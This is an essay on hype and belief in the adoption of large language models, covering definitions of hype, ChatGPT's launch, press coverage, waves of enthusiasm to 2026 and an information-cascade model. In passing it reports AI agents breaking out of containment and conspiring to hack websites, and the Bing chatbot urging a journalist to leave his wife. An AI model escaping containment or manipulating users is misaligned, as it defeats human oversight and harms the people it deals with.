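# Hype and Belief in the Adoption of Large Language Models

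## What is hype, and how does it differ from a well-founded expectation?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage and software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, an enormous number of times. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chat service that uses such a model. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks by itself, using software and files as a person would. It issues a command, receives the result and issues the next command, sometimes for hours.

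These systems are now very widely used. In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news report. In February it had 900 million. That month, about half of American adults said they used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), compared with a third in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Regular use is less common. Half of American employees used AI at work in some form, but only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to a Gallup poll reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026).

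The same years brought waves of enthusiasm and doubt about what LLMs would do next. In sociology, an expectation is a publicly circulating claim about what a technology will do that guides what people do now. Scholars of hype broadly agree that it involves a surge of such expectations, but they disagree about whether the claims have to be exaggerated. This matters a good deal once some of the boldest claims start to come true.

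### Two ways to define hype

The critical tradition starts from pop music and advertising. *Notes on Hype* (Powers, 2012) defines hype as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion" which ends in "a crisis of value". One of its examples is the Black Kids, a Florida band that had only four recorded songs and no record contract by late 2007, but had already received a glowing review on the influential music site Pitchfork and praise in *The New York Times*. A backlash followed within months. The episode counts as hype because promotion raised hopes that the band could not meet. The definition does not require exaggeration, so in principle this could happen even if every reviewer had been sincere.

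*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became an object of hype, adds exaggeration to the definition. It describes hype as a social dynamic in which people stage and circulate a promise of value that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Bareis also drops the requirement of a crisis, arguing that somebody always profits from hype, even as it fades. The people who drive hype, whom Bareis calls "hypers", don't much care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for such talk is "bullshit", and it differs from lying because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. A definition on the website of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) also lists "exaggerated claims", alongside promotion and collective frenzy.

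Pollock and Williams, of the University of Edinburgh, take the other side in their book *After Hype*, treating hype as a surge of attention, excitement and expectation that may prove right or wrong. Their main reason is that nobody can check the early claims for a radical technology when promoters make them. There has been no time to collect performance data. The product improves as people learn to use it, so its first results are a poor guide to later ones. Some products also become useful only once many people have them. A claim may therefore be unverified at that stage without being deceptive.

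They go further and suggest that some inflation may be useful, borrowing an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman. In 1967 Hirschman argued that people often begin ambitious projects because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find solutions they would never have looked for otherwise. This seems right about some projects, but it's weak as a general defence, since plenty of ruined projects must have started with the same underestimate. (Whether hype does harm on balance is a separate dispute.)

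The two camps are closer than they first appear, since Pollock and Williams list exaggeration as a typical feature of hype, though not a necessary one. Neutrality is also hard to maintain in practice. In 2005, the media researcher Peter Vasterman tried to define a "media-hype" without condemning it, purely as a self-reinforcing wave of news set off by one event. Powers objected that researchers still have to judge when journalists are making news rather than reporting it, which they can't determine by counting stories.

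### Promises, bubbles, fashions and visions

Hype is often confused with related ideas such as a promise, which is narrower because it names a problem and a way to solve it. Juvo, a company founded by the entrepreneur Steve Polsky in 2014, made a promise when it undertook to give people with little access to banks a digital financial identity, built from records of how they topped up their prepaid phones. The company's projection that such identities could add $250 billion to the world economy was closer to hype, because it gave investors and journalists a sense of how excited to be but no explanation of how the product would work.

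A speculative bubble is a rise in asset prices far above what later earnings justify, usually followed by a sharp fall, as with internet company shares in the late 1990s. Bubbles need hype, but hype can also build around something people can't buy shares in, such as the band Black Kids.

Management fashions are short-lived beliefs among managers that some technique, such as Total Quality Management, is the most advanced way to run an organisation. Managers can attend to only a few fashions at a time, so an old one usually has to fade before a new one catches on. Hyped technologies can coexist much more easily, and industry analysts now follow hundreds at once.

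A shared vision is a picture of a whole future society. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a version of one in February 2023 when he called the transition to a world with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) perhaps the most important project in human history. Interest in a particular chatbot can surge and collapse within a year, but a vision like this tends to outlast any one product and carry over to the next.

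### The symmetry rule

Suppose that in 2023 one programmer came to believe that AI would soon write most software because everyone on the team said so, while a programmer at another company dismissed the idea because nobody on that team took it seriously. Both followed the crowd, even if events later favour the first. Explaining their beliefs by who turned out to be right would wrongly credit the first with having seen the evidence. The technology moves so fast that the verdict on a claim can change within a year, and the explanation would then have to change too, although nothing about 2023 had changed.

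The sociologist of science David Bloor proposed a rule against this mistake in 1976. The sociology of knowledge, he said, should look for the causes of belief, be impartial between true and false beliefs, and apply its methods to itself. It should also be symmetrical: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs" (quoted in the course notes *SOCI 325*). Bloor's opponents were historians and philosophers who explained the acceptance of true theories by good reasons, and brought in politics, money or religious prejudice only when scientists got something wrong. Shahryari (2021) points out in *A Tension in the Strong Program* that the rule requires the same *kinds* of cause for every belief, not identical causes.

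In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor said that symmetry requires "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and that it makes no sense unless some beliefs are true and others false. He flatly rejected the view, which critics have often attributed to symmetry, that all beliefs are equally good.

Shahryari raises a more serious objection. Bloor also held that reasons are social, because a community has to settle what counts as evidence for what. Shahryari argues that a historian who explains true beliefs by reasons and false ones by social pressure is then using social causes in both cases, so Bloor has no grounds to object. This looks like a real problem for Bloor's full theory, but less of one for the modest version needed to study beliefs about AI. Bloor allowed from the start that other causes work alongside social ones, so the causes of a programmer's belief can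 include watching an agent repair a fault, a colleague's enthusiasm, or a salary that depends on the technology. Applying the modest version means looking for all of these causes among both believers and sceptics.

*How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview from March 2026, opens with the entrepreneur Elon Musk's forecast that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by the end of the next at the latest. The guests were just as confident. The sociologist Andreu Belsunces said AI was incapable of delivering the profit it promises. Asked which stories were especially malignant, the journalist Marché Arends began with the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, is real. Musk sells AI, while Arends had spent a year investigating companies that recruit African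 workers to train LLMs. Each had seen things the other had not and had professional reasons to notice some facts more than others, but these differences don't settle who was right.

### Two test cases

An expectation is well-founded if the evidence available at the time supported it, regardless of whether it spread in a surge or came true.

OpenAI aimed to have a billion people using ChatGPT every week by the end of 2025, a bold target for which direct evidence could not exist. The company's remarkable growth (100 million users by February 2023) gave the target some grounds, and a target is partly a statement of intent, so this isn't a pure case of a groundless claim. OpenAI reached the target about seven months late. At the end of July 2026, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that the figure was close, and a day later BNN Bloomberg (2026) published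 *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

Whether the target was hype depends, on Powers's definition, on when one asks. In January 2026 the promise had failed, and if that failure amounts to a crisis of value, the target was hype. By August it was much harder to call it that. Bareis's definition is easier to reconcile with the outcome, because someone indifferent to the truth can still turn out to be right. But applying it requires knowing OpenAI's motives and judging how plausible the target was when the company set it, and it is not clear that outsiders can do either well. For Pollock and Williams, the target was part of a surge of expectation and so was hype whatever happened next. Their definition is easy to apply, but a buyer who hears that a product is hyped by this definition learns only that many people are excited about it.

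They would add that the target may have helped to produce the result. A company that aims for a billion users can use that target to raise money, then spend the money on serving people for free. Sociologists call it performativity when a claim about the future helps bring that future about. This makes it harder to judge whether the claim was well founded, because some of the grounds for it appeared only after the company had used the claim to raise money.

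In 2011 the research firm Gartner judged that cloud computing (renting computing power and storage over the internet) was suffering a backlash after months of inflated hype, and that internet television and tablet computers were close to being overhyped. Powers, writing soon afterwards, described the cloud backlash in Gartner's account as deserved. Cloud computing and internet television both went on to become ordinary, so anyone who took Gartner's judgement as a reason to expect little of either was wrong. In Gartner's defence, its "hype cycle" holds that technologies usually recover from disappointment, so the judgement concerned the mood of 2011 and not the long run. That is fair, but it also makes the judgement very hard to refute, like a bold forecast whose deadline can slip.

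Powers and Bareis, who offer the critical definitions, both define hype through promotion, so they neither name excessive doubt nor explain how it spreads. The neutral definition also leans towards optimism, since it refers to heightened expectations. However, Pollock and Williams do notice that calling a technology overhyped can deter investment and cause a project to fail when it might have succeeded, which means doubt can be performative too. One possible motive, from Powers, is that calling something hype sets the speaker apart from the people who fell for it.

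Bareis wrote that the peak of the chatbot hype "seems to have passed", and ChatGPT's weekly users then grew by a third between February and December 2026. The remark could still be right, because excitement can fade while use spreads, but the growth counts against reading it as a sign that people were losing interest in the product.

The neutral definition seems better for explaining beliefs whose truth is still unsettled, because people can apply it before the outcome is known. But it works only alongside a separate judgement about the evidence. The critical definitions have the advantage of requiring that judgement from anyone who uses them.

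### Promoters, selectors and audience

"You cannot hype alone," Bareis told Hendrix. Hype involves promoters, selectors, and an audience. Promoters build a technology, speak for it, or both. Many scientists and engineers do little promotion, while some consultants and journalists do hardly anything else. Selectors decide which claims deserve money or endorsement. They include investors, corporate buyers, and the industry analysts who sell those buyers assessments of technology companies. The audience reads and repeats claims, tries out the technology, and argues about it. Bareis calls the audience a "complicit collaborator" because promoters' claims have no effect without its attention.

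Juvo's early history shows the three at work. Analysts did not know what to make of the company because it fitted none of their categories. Juvo then hired specialists in dealing with analysts, who renamed its business "Financial Identity as a Service". Analysts accepted the new category, an article in *Forbes* introduced it to a wider public, and Mastercard began helping to build the market. The description of the business changed, and selectors became willing to repeat it, but the product hardly figured in these events. This kind of work is now an industry. *After Hype* estimates that the analysts' market is worth $10 billion and has more than 1,000 firms, and that some 10,000 people manage relations with analysts.

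People move between these roles. An investor in a company has a strong reason to promote it, and a user who posts an impressive result is promoting the product without being paid. This is partly why scholars disagree about responsibility. Arends treats hype as a tool that powerful people use and asks who is responsible for the damage, while Bareis studies how it spreads through a whole society, including through journalists and critics. Bareis told Hendrix that critics who attack a sensational claim about rogue AI also give it more publicity and draw attention away from older, duller problems that need it.

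## How did the enthusiasm for ChatGPT and its successors start and grow?

In the early 1990s the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente studied why companies were putting money into membrane technology, an advanced way of filtering liquids and gases. The engineers he met were more often interested in what Shell was planning, or how far firms in California had got, than in finding a problem and solving it, which is how engineers are usually thought to work. They had heard that membranes were promising, and each competitor who acted on the promise made it look more solid to the rest. One interviewee even counted van Lente's research as evidence, reasoning that membrane technology had to be worth taking into account if someone from a university was describing its history.

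### From promise to requirement

Van Lente described what happens next as a cycle. A general promise attracts interest. Funders, users and regulators turn it into specific requirements and then judge progress against them. Depending on the results, the promoters strengthen, qualify or drop the promise, and the cycle starts again. Backers often tolerate a shortfall for a while, and a success brings in new money and allies.

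In January 2023, in an interview that Bareis quotes, Altman said that the benefits of AI could be "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine". This promise was too vague to check, so no product could fall short of it. By August 2025, when OpenAI released its model GPT-5, the promise had become much more specific. Altman said users would be talking to a "legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", according to the online magazine Meer. People judged GPT-5 against that description, and many were disappointed. Altman then conceded that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release, as *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported. This was a revision in van Lente's sense, because Altman admitted mistakes with one product's release but kept the larger promise.

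Doubters also set requirements for AI. In the blog post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, even sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Aaronson wrote in September 2026 that all of this had now happened.

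### Why the launch mattered

Expectations about a technology tend to build around an event, such as a conference, a press release or a large investment. For LLMs, that event was the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The technology already existed. OpenAI had sold developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020, and Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot in August 2022. BlenderBot gave wrong answers, Meta shut it down, and few people outside the field took much notice.

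ChatGPT also made things up. Bareis argues that OpenAI released it anyway in order to be first, leaving the public to find the faults, and that the first impression was decisive because first impressions are easier to create than to correct. This argument probably understates the difference between the two chatbots. ChatGPT was much better at following instructions and holding a conversation, and a worse product launched in the same way might also have failed.

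ChatGPT's form helped it attract attention. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of automation because people could picture them, while programmable logic controllers, the electronic units that run factory machinery, arguably changed more and got hardly any attention. People could try ChatGPT themselves, since anyone with an internet connection could type a question and show the answer to a friend.

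### Claims without a yardstick

In late 2022 there was no agreed way to measure a machine that would write a poem, a legal letter or a computer program on request. A company buying new payroll software can compare it with the old software, but radical technologies often don't fit the tests that buyers and journalists normally use, and they create uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. Even a very bold claim is then hard to rule out, so people consider it, and that encourages others to make bold claims of their own.

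Within days of ChatGPT's launch, Elon Musk posted that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off. In March 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that AI was as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet. Neither claim was absurd, but nobody could have tested either at the time.

The argument explains less as the technology gets older. Users could and did compare GPT-5 with the model before it. Mathematicians have for centuries had a standard for judging whether a proof is valid, and software can now check each step. A shortage of tests therefore can't be why people came to accept bold claims about AI and mathematics in 2026.

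### Four stories about chatbots

Bareis studied the period from November 2022 to August 2024 using three sets of sources: the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions; public statements by 17 prominent figures, among them Altman, Musk and Gates; and 86 *New York Times* articles, hand-picked from more than 800 search results. Four elements recur in the story Bareis reconstructs from these sources.

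Bareis uses the term "strategic ignorance" for the way companies presented chatbots as if they were stores of knowledge. ChatGPT's opening page invited people to ask it anything, although at first the model could not look anything up. Meta's page made a similar offer. But Bareis concedes in a footnote that half of the pages in the sample, those for Google's Gemini, IBM's WatsonX and the French chatbot Le Chat, avoided exaggerated promises.

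The "weird and eerie" element is alarm at chatbots that seemed to have dark intentions. In February 2023 the *Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Frightening stories like this drew as much attention to the technology as praise did.

The *Times* also described a battle between technology companies, in stronger terms than the executives used. It ran headlines about an arms race, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the paper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. The companies were competing, though. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google, pointed out that a company seeking profits could not simply let Bing take over from Google's search engine. Van Lente's engineers had reasoned about Shell in much the same way.

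The last element, "crossing the line of the normal", covers talk of salvation and apocalypse. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Bareis regards the letter as the peak of the frenzy. A statement in May ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its wording in a speech that September.

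All four stories circulated, but the study can't show how common they were, because Bareis interpreted metaphors and storylines without counting them. The 17 figures are all men, and Bareis found them largely by following who referred to whom, a method almost bound to turn up a close-knit elite. One of them is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month ChatGPT came out, which left him little chance to promote chatbots. The study uses a single newspaper to represent the whole press. Bareis acknowledges that the study also has no figures on investment or share prices.

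The charge of exaggeration also depends on an outdated view of the technology. Bareis writes that LLMs were not designed for historical facts or logic, so their mistakes in these areas are unsurprising. This was a fair warning to someone using ChatGPT in 2022, but it poorly predicted what later models would do, as the proofs of 2026 show.

### What users could correct

Anna Brattström of the University of St Andrews and Hassan Hamadi, a doctoral student at Lund University, studied how ordinary users reacted to ChatGPT, using about 200,000 posts on X from its first five months. Users described it as anything from complete nonsense to a revolution. According to the University of St Andrews' *Don’t believe the GenAI hype* (2026), the researchers concluded that ChatGPT broke the usual pattern in which a company promotes a vision and everyone else accepts it. Anyone could try the product immediately,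 and people shared what they learned about what it could and couldn't do. Once they had learned enough, the wildest predictions lost support, but interest in the technology continued.

This seems hard to reconcile with Bareis, because the posts run to about the end of April 2023, after the open letter that Bareis treats as the peak of the frenzy. So people on X were apparently growing more moderate while prominent men were warning about the fate of civilisation.

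Both accounts could be right, because the claims were different. Users in 2023 could check within a minute whether ChatGPT had got a date wrong, but they could not check what its successors would be doing in 2026. Free access is therefore a good check on exaggeration about the current product, and a much weaker one on forecasts. It may even mislead people, if they see a chatbot make a silly mistake and conclude that the next one will be no better. So a prediction that lost support on X in 2023 was not necessarily false.

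The two studies conflict on the role of the audience. Bareis portrays readers as passive, awed spectators who are complicit because they watch without questioning, but the users in Brattström and Hamadi's study asked a lot of questions. Brattström and Hamadi have better evidence on this point, since Bareis did not examine what ordinary users wrote. Still, people who post on X about new software are an unusual group, and some of the moderation in enthusiasm might simply reflect the most excitable posters moving on.

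China offers a rough comparison, because few people there had easy access to ChatGPT. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) cites a study by Chen, Chen and Lu, which found that Chinese news outlets nevertheless amplified the global enthusiasm, often in sensational terms, and relied heavily on technology companies and their executives as sources. This fits the idea that hands-on use restrains hype, but the support is weak because Chinese and American media differ in many other ways.

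### Newspapers before and after the launch

If the press had promoted AI for years, that might help explain ChatGPT's success. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) tested this possibility using coverage from July 2021 to June 2022, just before the boom. Three trained coders read 208 articles about AI from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* and recorded, among other things, whether each one stressed benefits or drawbacks and whether it used the language of hype or of disappointment.

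Most articles expressed neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was more common than hype. One *Times* article presented Watson, IBM's once-famous AI system, as a sobering example of hubris. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of the articles and the reverse was true in 37%, but over half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Only five raised the fear of mass job losses. Few writers mentioned AGI, and those who did tended to treat it as unrealistic.

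Vicsek and her colleagues call something hype only if it combines grand language with a rise in attention. The number of AI articles in these three newspapers rose from 2016, peaked in 2019 and then fell, before surging in 2023. The researchers conclude that AI was not in a hype phase in the year they studied. Three newspapers can't represent the whole American press, but the result is evidence against the idea that newspapers had primed the public for ChatGPT. Journalists who described AI's progress as slow and incremental in early 2022 had reasonable grounds, but their cautious coverage was out of date within a year or so.

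Vicsek said in Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future* (2026) that ChatGPT arrived when media attention was rising again. She is right that the press had largely overlooked generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) when it already worked. But her claim that the technology was mature well before 2022 is too strong, given how much the models have improved since.

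Benefits dominated 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers describing their own systems were enthusiastic too, so financial interest isn't the only explanation. Part of the gap must also come from the choice of story rather than the choice of sources. Reporters call the company about a product launch and its critics about a scandal, and they have a fair idea of the article's tone before they call.

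Journalism is also an industry that has to decide what to do about AI. Lewis and colleagues distinguish five things that hype does there:

- It directs attention, so that people who embrace or loudly resist AI gain standing as experts.
- It guides spending. At the news agency Associated Press, staff found it easier to get resources for a project once they had labelled it an AI project.
- It sends signals to the public, both through coverage of AI and through news organisations showing off their own use of it.
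- It mobilises outside action, from licensing deals with OpenAI to union contracts that limit automation.
- It makes journalists reconsider what their job is.

This is a framework, not a measurement, but the Associated Press case shows how hype can affect even people who don't believe it. An editor who suspects that AI is overrated still has a reason to mention it in a budget request.

Lewis and colleagues also argue that journalists sustain hype by repeatedly failing to cover AI critically. Vicsek's results seem to contradict them, but the two mostly concern different periods and use "critical" differently. Vicsek's coders looked for costs and shortcomings, while Lewis and colleagues are more concerned with the underlying assumption that AI will inevitably change society. They cite a study of leading newspapers in the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands that found little challenge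 to this assumption. An article can list many faults in AI and still make it. Given how many people now use ChatGPT, the assumption looks more like a correct forecast than a failure of journalism.

Commercial pressure also encourages hype in journalism. Bareis told Hendrix that a journalist who sees a big statement from Altman and wants clicks is already taking part in the hype. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, traces hype partly to the profession's own norms and partly to the algorithms that determine what people see.

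### The waves since 2022

Much of the early enthusiasm, from November 2022 to mid-2023, arose because ChatGPT made an existing kind of model free and easy to use. People claimed much more for it than it could reliably do. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a substantial improvement, so even in this period the excitement was partly about better models. The letters about pauses and extinction concerned future systems, and the public had only the signatories' judgement to go on about those.

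Doubts persisted from mid-2023 to mid-2025. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a leading critic of LLMs, asked in August 2023 whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud, but he later admitted in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* that enthusiasm had kept rising. New capabilities probably played a larger part in that rise than before, as companies released models that reason through a problem before answering and agents that write software.

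In May 2025 von der Leyen said that the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, not around 2050 as it had previously thought. Scientists and campaign groups accused her of hyping AI, and Bareis uses the episode to show how far hype had spread into politics. Her prediction turned out to be about right, at least in mathematics.

**August to October 2025.** This downturn is the clearest case of opinion falling while capability rose. GPT-5 was better than the model it replaced, but an AI researcher quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) called it "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting". Altman then told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, according to the San Francisco news site Gazetteer SF. Around the same time, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) claimed that 95% of organisations were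 getting no return from generative AI.

*U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 3.5% and those in the software company Palantir by nearly 10%. The MIT study had blamed companies' failure to learn how to use the models, not the quality of the models (Fortune, 2025), but this does not seem to have reassured investors much. *The AI vibe shift is upon us* (Morrow, 2025) listed several setbacks, including Meta's freeze on AI hiring shortly after it offered signing bonuses of $100 million.

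By October the Bank of England had warned of a bubble, and stories about a coming "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up, were multiplying, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025). The technology had not got worse, but expectations had risen faster than it had improved. The disappointment also reflected experience, because businesses had tried the tools and many had not yet profited from them. That was a reason to doubt how quickly investors would recover their money. It was a much weaker reason to think that progress had stalled, though many people confused the two.

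Confidence in LLMs returned in February 2026, helped by a viral essay from the entrepreneur Matt Shumer. The British opinion site UnHerd attributed the revival to social contagion, apocalyptic warnings, and companies that paid influencers as much as $600,000 to promote their products. But it said confidence had fallen earlier because businesses had tested LLMs and were not impressed. This breaks the symmetry rule, because it credits only the doubters with reasons for their view. Pessimism can also spread by contagion, and some of the new believers had been using agents that worked.

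The money paid to influencers is good evidence that companies were manufacturing some of the talk, but not that all of it was baseless. UnHerd also maintained that making models larger no longer guaranteed improvement, but within months AI was solving famous open problems. The craze for OpenClaw, a free agent program, suggests that people were trying the technology as well as repeating claims about it. In this wave, a great deal of hype probably also alerted people to a real advance they had missed.

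In autumn 2026, the capabilities clearly came before the enthusiasm. In early October OpenAI released 372 papers of new results in mathematics and computer science. In November AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, and software verified the proof. Some mathematicians objected. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release because mathematicians had not asked for the work, and that the group drew a good deal of mockery. Its complaint was about who should do mathematics and did not undermine the results.

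Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he had no doubt that uses would follow once people understood the new ideas. This is an expectation in the sociologists' sense, and past cases support it fairly well.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) went further and raised the possibility of a "singularity", a point beyond which machines drive progress faster than people can follow. It concluded that this point had not arrived, because people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, but added that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It listed the Riemann proof and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity among the achievements of ten days in November. The proof is finished, but a theory of gravity must also agree with nature, which no proof checker can establish.

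## How do beliefs about AI spread through a community?

Few people who now believe that AI can prove major theorems have read any of the proofs. They trust mathematicians, who trust proof-checking software and each other. People get most of their knowledge by trusting others, which usually serves them well. But people who each sensibly trust those before them can still all be wrong, and a simple model shows how often this happens.

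### When copying is sensible

In an information cascade, people sensibly ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how cascades start.

Suppose a new AI tool is equally likely to be worth adopting or not, and colleagues decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each has a private signal, such as the result of a quick test, that is right with probability p, where p is above one half. Each also sees what earlier colleagues chose, but not their signals.

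The first person has only their own signal and follows it. The second can infer the first person's signal from that choice. If the second person's own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person flips a coin. Suppose both adopt the tool. The third person knows that the first signal was good and that the second probably was. One bad signal is too weak to outweigh this, so the third person adopts the tool whatever their own signal. The fourth person learns nothing new from that choice, so they adopt it too, as does everyone after them. If the first two people had made different choices, their signals would have cancelled out and the third person would have been in the same position as the first.

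To find the chance that the group settles on the wrong choice, take the first two people again. Both go wrong if the first has a misleading signal (probability 1−p) and the second either has one too (1−p) or has a correct signal and loses the coin toss (p/2). Multiplying gives (1−p)(2−p)/2. They split with probability p(1−p), and the next pair then faces the same chances. So the overall chance of a wrong cascade, W, satisfies

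W = (1−p)(2−p)/2 + p(1−p)W

and therefore

W = (1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)).

| Chance that a signal is right | One person alone goes wrong | A cascade goes wrong | A majority vote of 11 signals goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |

The crowd does only slightly better than one person deciding alone, however large it gets. Eleven colleagues who pooled their test results would do much better. Cascades also start quickly. When signals are right 60% of the time, fewer than one group in a thousand is still without a cascade after ten people have decided.

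The resulting consensus is fragile. A million people may have adopted because of two good signals, or one and a coin toss, and everyone in the model knows this. Public news slightly weaker than one person's own test is therefore enough to make the next person consult their own signal again. Peer pressure, by contrast, grows as more people join. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a village in New Mexico where the share of growers using a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

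A fragile consensus can be useful because the crowd can still correct it. If people's private signals are right 75% of the time, the crowd ends up right 81% of the time without public signals, and 98% of the time with about ten public signals for every thousand people.

### What changes when anyone can try the product

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for AI tools. Anyone can try ChatGPT repeatedly for free, so nobody has to rely on a single signal. Users also post their results, which lets people see each other's evidence as well as each other's decisions. In the model, enough bad results will then eventually change the crowd's view. The X users of early 2023 whom Brattström and Hamadi studied seem to have corrected one another in roughly this way.

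Real communities also differ from the model in ways that make errors more likely. In the model, each person's signal is independent, but a thousand people who watch the same demonstration share one signal. The right answer also varies between people, since a tool that suits a programmer may be useless to a nurse. It changes as language models improve, too, so someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 has good evidence only about a version that has since been replaced.

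Mistaken doubt about a current product may well outlast mistaken enthusiasm. A firm that adopts a useless tool finds out by using it, but a firm that rejects a useful one learns nothing more unless it tries again. The basic model leaves this out because nobody in it learns from experience.

The model fits forecasts best, because people can't check a forecast by trying a product, so they look at what others believe. It may also describe companies that buy expensive systems, although their managers also have reputational reasons to do what other companies do.

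### Trust in insiders

In the model, if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies that choice, even when that person's information is only slightly more accurate. Later people would be better off if the first person knew slightly less than the rest, because the second person would then choose independently, and the others could learn from that choice.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. The post had 70 million views within days, according to *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026), a newsletter sympathetic to the warning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but thought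 his company was trying its best. His post had about 22 million views. Two members of Congress who shared these warnings and demanded action got roughly 10,000 views each.

View counts are a crude measure, but the gap suggests that people wanted to hear from insiders. Insiders are worth listening to because they see systems before the public does, and because resigning requires a sacrifice, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than a press release. But Coxon's posts partly reported what his colleagues believed, and colleagues who talk every day don't form their views independently, so their shared worry is weaker evidence than if the same number of researchers had reached that view separately.

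### Vocabulary and boundaries

In the cascade model, people only watch each other, but people in real communities also use phrases that settle an argument in advance. Sceptics call an LLM a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer defends the phrase as a description of how the systems work, and adds, "It doesn't matter what LLMs can do". For someone who uses the phrase this way, no performance by a new model would count as evidence against it.

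The Silicon Valley motto "strong opinions, weakly held" lets people make a bold forecast and later drop it without much embarrassment. Michelle Venetucci of Yale used it as the title of a conference paper on hype, listed in STS Italia's *Technoscience for Good* (2025). She argues that critics focus too much on what people in Silicon Valley believe and too little on the speculative finance system they work in. This correction seems useful, because a founder who has to raise money every year or two needs to express a strong opinion, whatever they privately think.

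*Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026), published in the *Social Science Computer Review*, provides the best direct evidence on how AI communities distinguish themselves from others. It reports interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors who worked with AI in New York. The interviewees contrasted their own work with that of "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, yet they drew on the same visions of AI transforming society and profited from them.

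The researchers call this symbolic boundary work, in which people define themselves by saying who they are not. It made the New York scene look legitimate and gave moral reasons for investing there. It also supported a different sense of timing, with its own urgency. So criticising hype can be a way to attract investment. The study covers one city, and interviews are better evidence of how people present themselves than of how they behave. Some of the New Yorkers may simply have been right that their companies were more sober.

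Evidence about other groups is more limited. *AI Hype, Imaginaries, and Industry Discourse*, a set of research notes by Giglietto, describes studies of posts about AI on LinkedIn and X. LinkedIn posts often portrayed technologists admiringly, and companies there responded to criticism by presenting themselves as the ones to solve the problem. Present harms, such as environmental damage and bias, came up mainly in dissenting posts on X. Someone who reads only one of these sites could easily misjudge what most people think.

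Critics of AI also sort people into camps. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna told the Californian broadcaster KQED that AI "boosters" and "doomers" are two sides of the same coin, since both treat the technology as enormously powerful. The comparison is fair about what the two groups share, but it also puts someone who wants to build superintelligence in the same camp as someone who quit their job to stop it, and makes it easy to dismiss both without examining the evidence of either.

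### "Something Big Is Happening"

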